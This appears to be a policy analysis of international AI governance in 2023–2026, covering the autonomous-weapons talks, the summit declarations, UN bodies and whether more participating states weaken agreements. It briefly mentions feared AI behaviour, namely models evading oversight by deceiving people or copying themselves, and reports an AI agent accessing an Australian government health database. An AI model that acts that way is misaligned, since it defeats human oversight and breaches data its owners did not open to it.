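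Other reports support the main points of this account. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times confirms that the parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Rauf also says that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions", though he was giving a personal view and may have heard this from others. The drafts in between came out of a closed meeting, and the evidence for them is Løvold's own account.

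In his headline, he blames Russia and the United States together, but the objections he reports from the final hours are all Russian. The evidence of American resistance comes mostly from the months before, when the United States argued for a non-binding text. He also overstates the outcome when he concludes that the two countries got what they sought. The United States had asked for a five-year mandate and a non-binding result. The new mandate lasts two years, and the experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

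### An achievement or an empty agreement?

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni said the parties had agreed to start work on an instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that Nakamitsu conceded Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding instrument "negotiated and even concluded" before the end of 2026. She insisted, however, that one was still possible.

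Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Austrian foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger, whose country was one of the seven proposing states, found the result disappointing, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة*.

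People disagree about the outcome partly because they compare it with different things. It is a modest advance on the experts' previous task, which was to list elements of an instrument, because they must now write the instrument by a fixed date and advise on its legal status. It is much weaker than Schialer's draft. The gap is smaller with the October resolution, which also referred to an "instrument" and did not specify in its central request whether it would be binding.

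The change of verb may also matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the finished treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate does not, and any party can veto a binding result in 2028. The parties have not agreed on any forbidden weapon, duty or means of checking compliance, so the outcome has no depth yet.

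Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. The pro-treaty states also had vetoes and could have done so. In Antalya that same weekend, the European Union and several island states refused a weak climate text. But they could fall back on the older wording on fossil fuels, whereas the CCW experts' mandate had ended in September, so without a deal the convention would have had no group working on autonomous weapons. A government that wanted to move the talks elsewhere, as happened with the landmine, cluster-munition and nuclear-ban treaties, might have found an open failure more useful than a weak mandate.

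### How much did the voting rule matter?

The voting rule mattered a great deal on the last night in Geneva. Under majority voting, Schialer's draft would probably have passed, and Russia could not have removed particular words just by objecting to them. Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the resulting protocol.

Still, the two decisions differed in more than the voting rule. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is a non-binding recommendation, so a government can vote for it to please its public or its neighbours without expecting to change its own army's plans. A negotiating mandate starts a process that may end in limits on weapons, so a reluctant government has more reason to resist it.

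The number of supporters also depends on how much they are asked to support. In October, 163 states voted to advance to negotiations on some kind of instrument. Løvold puts the number that have signalled support for a treaty at 130. Around 100 wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. About a dozen supported a one-year deadline during the conference. These figures come from different counts, and the CCW has fewer members than the UN, so the drop is imprecise, but it suggests that many of the 163 would have hesitated over a text that banned particular weapons. Some of the gap between New York and Geneva therefore reflects what states were asked to support.

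The CCW's history also shows that consensus can produce a strict rule. In 1995 its parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. The convention had fewer parties then, but the United States and Russia were already among them. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, so accepting the ban meant giving up little. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and the governments that are furthest ahead with autonomous ones would give up much more under a strict rule.

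The size of the CCW doesn't explain the veto either. The United States and Russia belonged to the convention long before it took up autonomous weapons, and any smaller forum of leading military powers would have included them. In the twelve-state example, this is like including the state that prefers 10 from the start, so that later arrivals cannot lower the limit further. The General Assembly, the larger of the two bodies, produced the stronger text. Wide participation may even have tightened the Geneva mandate a little, because pressure from the majority is the most obvious reason the United States accepted two years instead of five.

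### Weapons and frontier models

Limits on civilian frontier AI would restrict far fewer states than limits on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make, so a ban would take an option away from almost any army, including those of small states with dangerous neighbours. An eastern European government that wants autonomous drones for defence could accept a limit on frontier training without giving up anything it was likely to build.

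Autonomous weapons and dangerous AI models also differ in whom they threaten. An autonomous weapon mainly threatens the other side, and a state that gives it up may lose a battle. A model that escapes its developers' control could harm the country that built it as much as any other, so that country has a selfish reason to want a limit, provided its rivals accept one too. The models' military uses weaken this reason, because governments may see any limit on the models as a limit on their armed forces.

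The laws of war already apply to every weapon, so states in Geneva that were reluctant to accept new prohibitions had a milder alternative, which was to "clarify" or "codify" existing law. No comparable body of international law covers training a frontier model, so negotiators would have to write the obligations from scratch. But compliance might be easier to check, because a very large data centre is hard to hide, whereas an inspector might not notice a software update that makes a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

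Developing countries may also be less united on civilian AI than the October vote suggests. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg interviewed Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. She recalled that some developing countries suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, a worry few governments have about autonomous weapons.

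Russia's role would change most. It is a major military power, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without it. But it hosts no company that builds the most capable AI models, so a limit on frontier training could work without its signature. If negotiators chose a forum that included Russia and gave every member a veto, Russia could block that limit too, perhaps over an issue unrelated to AI, such as the European Union's right to speak. Unlike in Geneva, the veto would then be a result of broader participation.

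## What has happened to AI commitments as more states joined?

At the AI summits that began in 2023, no government has had a veto like the one Russia used in Geneva. The host government circulates a draft, may revise it, and publishes the final text with a list of those that endorse it. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States did in Paris in 2025, but it can't stop the host from publishing it. If adding participants weakened these declarations, it was mainly because hosts wanted more signatures.

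The commitments became weaker as more states joined. The table also includes a Council of Europe treaty, the only one of these texts that can bind a state.

| Text | Who took part | Is catastrophic risk named? | Thresholds | What governments promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | None | Shared research on risks; national policies based on risk | No country represented there |
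| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe" risks, including biological weapons | A plan to identify them | Proposals before the next summit | China |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | 46 members, 11 other states and the EU negotiated it | No | None | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | China and Russia took no part |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission | No | None | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, United Kingdom |
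| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No | None | Voluntary projects, mostly on access to AI | Neither main developer state |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | Not among the four points of convergence | Not among the four points | No negotiated commitments | Nothing to sign; the United States sent working-level officials |

### From catastrophic harm to voluntary projects

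The United States and China both endorsed the strongest description of the danger. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and systems that escape human control. They promised much less than this language might suggest, agreeing to build a shared understanding of the risks and adopt policies that could differ with "national circumstances".

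Governments issued two main texts in Seoul six months later, both reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including all of those ten, and the EU signed a more specific statement. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk, which were that a model might help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

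The larger group therefore produced the tighter text. This may only mean that leaders left the details to their ministers, but it does not fit well with the idea that every added state weakens a declaration. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Seoul list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but includes Mexico and New Zealand.

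The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but focused mostly on access, jobs, energy use and the concentration of the AI market. Companies continued to work on thresholds. According to a UK Government press release, 16 of them had promised in Seoul to set their own, with input from governments.

The declaration issued a year later in New Delhi does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of frontier AI and how to address them. In the New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they agreed that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times, describing projects such as a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI and a charter on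 access to computing resources.

Press counts of the New Delhi signatories vary because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the total rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed. The official list now has 92 names. It includes all of the 27 countries that had planned in Seoul to identify thresholds, except Nigeria and Turkey. Governments that had endorsed a stricter text were evidently willing to endorse a milder one, as the minimum model of bargaining predicts.

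None of the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi required any government to restrain a company, so they had little depth to lose. But by New Delhi, the declarations had dropped a shared acknowledgement of the danger and a plan to draft proposals. That still matters because negotiators like to start from wording that governments have already accepted. A diplomat who wants thresholds in a treaty can cite the Seoul statement, but a reluctant government can reply that far more countries have since endorsed a text without them.

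### How companies got a partial exemption

The 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated a convention on AI with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. An early draft applied the same rules to public bodies and private companies. In the final version, adopted in May 2024, the full set of duties applies automatically only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply those duties or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures".

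The United States, an observer at the Council, led the push for the change. It wanted the treaty to cover governments' own use of AI, and to cover companies only where a state chose to include them. According to press reports at the time, the United Kingdom, a member, and Canada, another observer, also supported a narrower scope. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered.

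As an observer, the United States had no vote on adopting the convention. It had influence because it could stay out, and an AI treaty without the country with the most important AI companies would have looked weak. It signed in September 2024, but within five months a new administration was refusing to endorse even the non-binding Paris statement. The members had loosened a permanent text to win the support of a government whose position soon changed.

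The convention is good evidence that wider participation can loosen an agreement, because negotiators changed a specific provision at the request of a state outside the organisation. But that state was the leading developer, and any serious agreement on frontier AI would have to include it. The change is weak evidence of what would happen if a hundred non-developer states joined.

The compromise also resembles the tailored obligations in Gilligan's model. The EU can apply the full duties to companies even if the United States does not, so US reluctance did not weaken the duties for everyone. Unfortunately, the flexibility does the most harm in the United States, which wanted to treat companies differently and has the most frontier developers. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It contains no capability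 thresholds, and the closest it comes to a red line is requiring each party to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

### A UN forum without power to decide

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus on a more inclusive arrangement, resolution 79/325. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes the two bodies it set up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and assess the evidence annually. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day meeting, open to every UN member, that alternates between Geneva and New York.

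The Dialogue's mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It cannot adopt binding rules, set a capability threshold or decide whether a state has crossed one. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, conclude that the UN lacks the explicit authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. The resolution also excludes military AI from the Dialogue. The panel has no power over policy either, and its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its scientific work.

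CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls the resolution a "minimum common denominator" outcome. Mishra and Manger are more positive, pointing out that it created institutions with members, deadlines and regular reports, whereas many consensus texts contain only vague commitments. Both descriptions are fair, because the resolution specifies how states will hold discussions but not what action they will take.

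Limiting the Dialogue to discussion probably made consensus possible. Four weeks after the United States let the resolution pass, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States would have had a much stronger reason to object in August if the Dialogue could have made rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by majority vote, with the United States and Paraguay voting against them.

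Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One of the co-chairs had announced 170 countries on the opening day, Donmez (2026) reported, but the lower figure is the official one. The meeting produced a summary written by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging:

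- AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list does not include restrictions on the most capable systems. In written submissions before the meeting, governments had also ranked help with building their own AI capacity above safety. But nobody was negotiating limits on AI, so the summary shouldn't count as a weak agreement on them. It is better evidence of what 163 delegations chose to discuss than of what limits they would have accepted.

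Several officials in Geneva doubted that the UN could go much further. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, thought that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Baerbock therefore argued, according to Donmez, that coalitions of willing countries should act before everyone agrees, as they have on climate change and human rights.

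### Did the extra states cause the weakening?

The texts in the table get weaker as more participants join, except for the Seoul statement. The new participants may have caused this, but so could the change of hosts or the change of government in Washington before the later meetings.

#### The United States changed its position

American policy is the strongest rival explanation. The United States endorsed international AI principles in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. Under Joe Biden it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention. Three weeks after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States did not sign the Paris statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. CSIS reports that in September 2025 Kratsios dismissed concern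 about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

Trump took this position to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, telling delegates that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). He compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to earlier warnings about climate change. The heads of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were due to brief the Security Council the next day and ask for nearly the opposite, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

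The United States had been present since Bletchley, so the change in its preferences could weaken a negotiation without any new state joining. In the twelve-state example, it is as if developer state A's preferred strictness fell from 20 to 5. An agreement between A and B alone would also fall from 20 to 5, and A would replace the state that prefers 10 as the least willing of the twelve.

Similar changes took place inside national governments, where the number of states could not have been the cause. The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. These changes show that "safety" was going out of favour even in the two countries that had done most to promote the word, though they do not prove that the institutes' work changed.

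The Trump administration objects to international bodies that could restrict American companies, but it will join voluntary projects and talk to China, its main rival. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and in June 2026 it signed a statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. When Trump spoke at the UN, American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other.

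#### Hosts chose different subjects

The summits' name changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. During 2024, France planned the Paris summit around public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance. Much of the new agenda was therefore in place before Trump returned to office. India organised its summit around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Safety and trust shared one theme, "Safe and Trusted AI", which appeared in the declaration under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI".

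The drafts suggest that hosts had settled the main content before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments received the Paris statement three days before the summit, with only "a minor update in the title" since the previous version. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi declaration dated 10 February, nine days before governments met. The draft is nearly identical to the final declaration, and neither has any language on risk. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that the organisers released the declaration a day later than expected, but any discussion in that extra day hardly changed the text.

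The extra states may still be partly responsible. The draft of 10 February had already been revised, and governments could have asked India to remove stronger wording before then. A host that hopes for 90 endorsements may also leave out anything divisive without being asked, as the drafter does in Cameron and McCarty's model.

Hosts may also choose a subject because the newcomers care about it. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developer, and many need electricity, data centres and trained people before they can make much use of AI. If they prefer to spend a summit on these problems, including them changes the agenda even if no one demands a looser limit. The remedy would then be to offer them assistance alongside safety rules, since removing their vetoes would not change what they want to discuss.

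A country may refuse to sign a text because it wants a stronger one. The United Kingdom did not sign in Paris, and a government spokesperson complained that the text had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing, Reuters reported, though Vance's speech suggests it did not want stronger governance. France therefore could not have won over both governments by only strengthening or only weakening the text. The British explanation may be partly diplomatic, since London had its own reasons for staying close to Washington, and a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which was no more demanding.

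#### Two rivals built separate groups

Competition between the United States and China makes both governments wary of rules that the other might shape. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies among its goals. China prefers to make rules through the UN, where many developing countries support it, and uses UN meetings to criticise American export controls. CSIS argues that rules based on international consensus would dilute American influence. That concern gives Washington a reason to resist a universal forum even if the rule under discussion is sensible.

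The United States and China have also each been recruiting partners. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories, and that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A government that wants access to chips or investment from either country may hesitate to support a limit that country opposes.

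But the rivalry was already intense in 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year before both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In 2026 they endorsed the much weaker New Delhi text. Rivalry can explain why neither country accepts a burdensome obligation unless the other does, but not why the later text lacks wording that both had already accepted.

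The change in American policy and the hosts' choice of agenda explain more of this decline than the number of states does. They fit the timing better, and there is direct evidence for both. The evidence that the number of states mattered is mostly the correlation in the table, plus the reasonable suspicion that hosts write milder texts for larger groups of states.

### Would a smaller meeting have done better?

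The G7 summit in Évian, France, offers a rough check. Leaders of seven rich democracies and the EU met there in June 2026, a few months after the New Delhi summit, and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other AI discussions focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They did not mention in their texts the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own framework for companies that develop advanced AI, although their digital ministers had updated it in May.

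So few states met at Évian that the size of the group can hardly explain why they did not agree on thresholds. The United States attended but China did not, and an American official could reasonably ask why the G7 should restrain its own companies while Chinese ones remained free to continue. Évian shows that a small meeting is not enough, but it can't show what a small meeting that included both main developers would achieve.

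The best example of that is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. It had little depth, but it contained a red line that no AI summit had adopted. This favours small meetings, because the two presidents could address a subject that concerned them directly without also having to agree on access to technology or development aid.

A convincing test would put the same proposal to a small and a large group of states at about the same time. Both groups would include the United States and China, use the same decision rule, and have officials of the same rank representing each government. The proposal could be the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for biological weapons and loss of human oversight. If the small group accepted it and the large group removed it, the number of states would be the likely cause. If the United States or China rejected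 it in both groups, limiting the meeting to fewer states would not have helped. If the small group refused it and the large group accepted it, pressure from the other states would have led to a stronger result.

The two Seoul texts come closest to this design, and there the larger group did better. But China signed neither, and the leaders and ministers considered different drafts. In the autonomous-weapons decisions of 2026, the voting rule changed while the participants stayed mostly the same, whereas this test would vary the participants and keep the voting rule fixed.

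Researchers could learn almost as much from the drafting history of a single summit. If India published its first draft of the New Delhi Declaration with each government's comments, anyone could check whether the text had ever included language on risk and who had wanted it removed. The Council of Europe case is so informative because that kind of record exists. Governments rarely release these comments, partly because delegates bargain more freely when they expect confidentiality. The host of the next summit could at least publish its opening draft with the final text, so readers could see whether missing commitments had been dropped in negotiation or never proposed by the host.

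## Do states without frontier AI want stricter limits?

Adding non-developer states can tighten an agreement only if they want tighter limits on catastrophic capabilities than developer states do. In 2026, non-developer governments made speeches about AI, signed calls to control it and voted on resolutions about it. These show widespread worry, but few of the governments have asked for any particular limit.

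### Speeches and signatures in September

At the General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In November a UN envoy put the number of leaders who mentioned AI at 135, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Both numbers measure attention to AI more than support for limits, because a leader who asked for a data centre adds as much to the count as one who warned about losing control of AI.

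Some governments had already run into problems with frontier systems. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Two days earlier, Albanese had signed the call for control of frontier models that Finland and Norway launched. This is better evidence than a speech because the signatories endorsed particular measures, including that companies test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The call also proposes a new institution. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

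The list of first signatories published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 people from 20 states, though press reports often describe them as 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the 20 states are European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states, and no Latin American or Caribbean state signed at the start. By 20 November, 32 states supported the call, about a sixth of the UN's members, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

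Even these states have not asked for a tight limit. The Finnish and Norwegian call does not seek to block or slow research, according to a Politico report relayed in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. In a statement issued the same week, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went much further, urging every country to license AI companies and halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, such as AI systems that improve themselves (Aguirre, 2026). A government could sign the call and still reject that halt.

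### A vote on nuclear command

In 2025, governments came closer to voting on a specific catastrophic use of AI. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and another on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly later adopted the nuclear resolution by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

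Because of its narrower subject, the text received 51 fewer votes in committee, mostly because states abstained. Still, well over half of the UN's members supported a text on a particular danger, even though two of the largest nuclear powers opposed it. This is probably the best evidence from recorded votes that states want tighter rules for a dangerous field in which they don't take part.

The same states might not vote for limits on frontier models. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so keeping AI out of their command systems takes nothing away from the others. A limit on frontier models might take away a medical or scientific tool that a poor country hoped to use. The 163 states that voted for the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons might not support such limits either.

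### What the Barbados summit asked for

The organisers of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026, did not plan to negotiate a text, though the summit should have been a good place for states without frontier AI to demand strict limits. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the final document was a political appeal by the hosts without firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

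The hosts' main request was for talks on what UN Secretary-General António Guterres called a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", dpa-AFX reported. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the summit that the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres told the summit he did not assume a single model for every country, and spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. All 193 UN members could accept such a framework without agreeing on a capability threshold. It might still lead to a stricter limit later by making compliance easier to check, since Guterres also wants it to have "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

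Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made more concrete demands. If a company's AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, she wants the company to pay. She also said that AI systems must be sold with an off switch that the buyer can use. These are real limits, but neither is a capability threshold. Liability applies after the damage and would deter a company only as far as a court could make it pay. An off switch would let Barbados shut down a product it had bought, but would not stop an agent that attacked the island from a server abroad.

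In a video message, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety and security from 9 November, signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories say they want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

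The availability of AI also took up much of the Barbados summit. In their Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, so that every country would have some basic computing power. Guterres wants a fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges, though the hosts named no donors.

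The United Arab Emirates shows how a government can want both limits on AI and AI models of its own. Its foreign minister signed the September call. In Barbados, another Emirati minister, Noura Al Kaabi, promoted the UAE's Falcon models and its investment in AI education, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). A state that trains its own models may support a limit while those models are well below it, then become less keen as they approach it.

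### Capacity before safety

Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisations and individuals sent the organisers more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that, among groups including governments, companies, academics and civil society, only governments put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

This counts against the simple version of the premise, that states without a developer care mainly about the danger. It also fits what developing countries had said earlier. When the General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Iraq stressed equitable access, capacity-building and full inclusion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

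But a ranking does not show how strict a limit any government wants. Suppose one government rates capacity-building 10 out of 10 and safety 9, while another rates them 3 and 2. Both rank capacity-building first, but only the first government is likely to work hard for a treaty on dangerous AI. Governments also had a practical reason to emphasise capacity at this meeting, since the Dialogue can help a ministry find trainers and donors but cannot restrain a company.

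Capacity-building can also be a safety measure. Gill cited figures from the World Development Report 2026 showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to digital emergencies such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. A government with no such team may ask for one before it asks for a limit on models it can't test. In Barbados, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A government that wants to know whether a model's safeguards work in those languages needs people and computers to test them.

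### The November vote on access

In the last week of November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release quoted in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian outlets such as CNews reported 42 abstentions.

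The draft covers only non-military AI. Its 13 points affirm the UN's role in discussing AI, support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that the sponsors also want to stop a few companies and states from monopolising AI and to widen developing countries' access to it. None of these press accounts mentions a capability threshold or a catastrophic risk.

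Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The table shows how some other states without frontier AI voted and whether they were among the first to sign the September call for control of frontier models.

| States | Vote on the Russian draft | Reported comment | First signatories of the September call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, India, Qatar | For | None | No |
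| Mexico | For | Respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue | No |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer states to take part in the next Dialogue | No |
| Australia, Canada | Against | Mainly procedural objections | Yes |
| New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections | No |
| Norway | Against | None | Yes |
| Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland | Against | None | No |

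No state in the table both signed the call and voted for wider access, but the reasons states gave do not suggest that non-developer states have split into one camp that wants control and another that wants access. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mostly to procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had started. None of them is reported to have argued that developing countries should have less access to AI.

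The draft probably lost some votes because Russia sponsored it. In July 2024 a Chinese resolution that also asked for wider access to AI had the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti. The Russian draft won 79 votes, or 43% of the states that voted or abstained, although the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov claimed that most delegations rejected the other side's arguments. The committee was not divided over the UN's AI bodies either. In February 2026 the Assembly had approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with American allies in Europe and Asia voting alongside Russia, China and many developing countries, Shorouk News reported. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against both the panel's members and the Russian draft, so states without a frontier developer do not always prefer international oversight.

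The vote therefore shows strong demand for access but very little about whether states want stricter limits, because a government that wanted to ban AI systems from copying themselves could have voted either way.

### What the public thinks

Surveys are another way to look for demand for strict limits, especially in countries whose governments have said little. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

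Public concern about AI does not determine a government's position on international limits. Americans are among the most worried and South Koreans among the least, but the American government rejects global governance of AI, while South Korea hosted the 2024 summit where ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks. Australia and Brazil have similarly worried publics, but they voted on opposite sides in November.

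Another 2025 survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. But 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Most non-developer states are emerging or poorer economies, so their citizens may be less inclined than Americans or Europeans to demand strict limits.

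Neither survey asked people where to set a threshold for catastrophic capabilities. Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs or fake videos, and someone who supports regulation may want a privacy law. Even a clear majority for strict limits would have little influence on a foreign ministry if few people voted on the issue. Public opinion could matter more after a serious accident, when a government would have to explain in public why it had opposed a limit.

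### Strict above the line, open below it

Many of these governments want a tight limit on the most dangerous capabilities and wide access to everything else. A single strictness scale cannot represent both wishes. If one government wants a strictness of 80 for catastrophic capabilities and 10 for all other AI, its average is 45. A second government that wants 45 for both gets the same score, although the two would disagree about almost every clause of a treaty.

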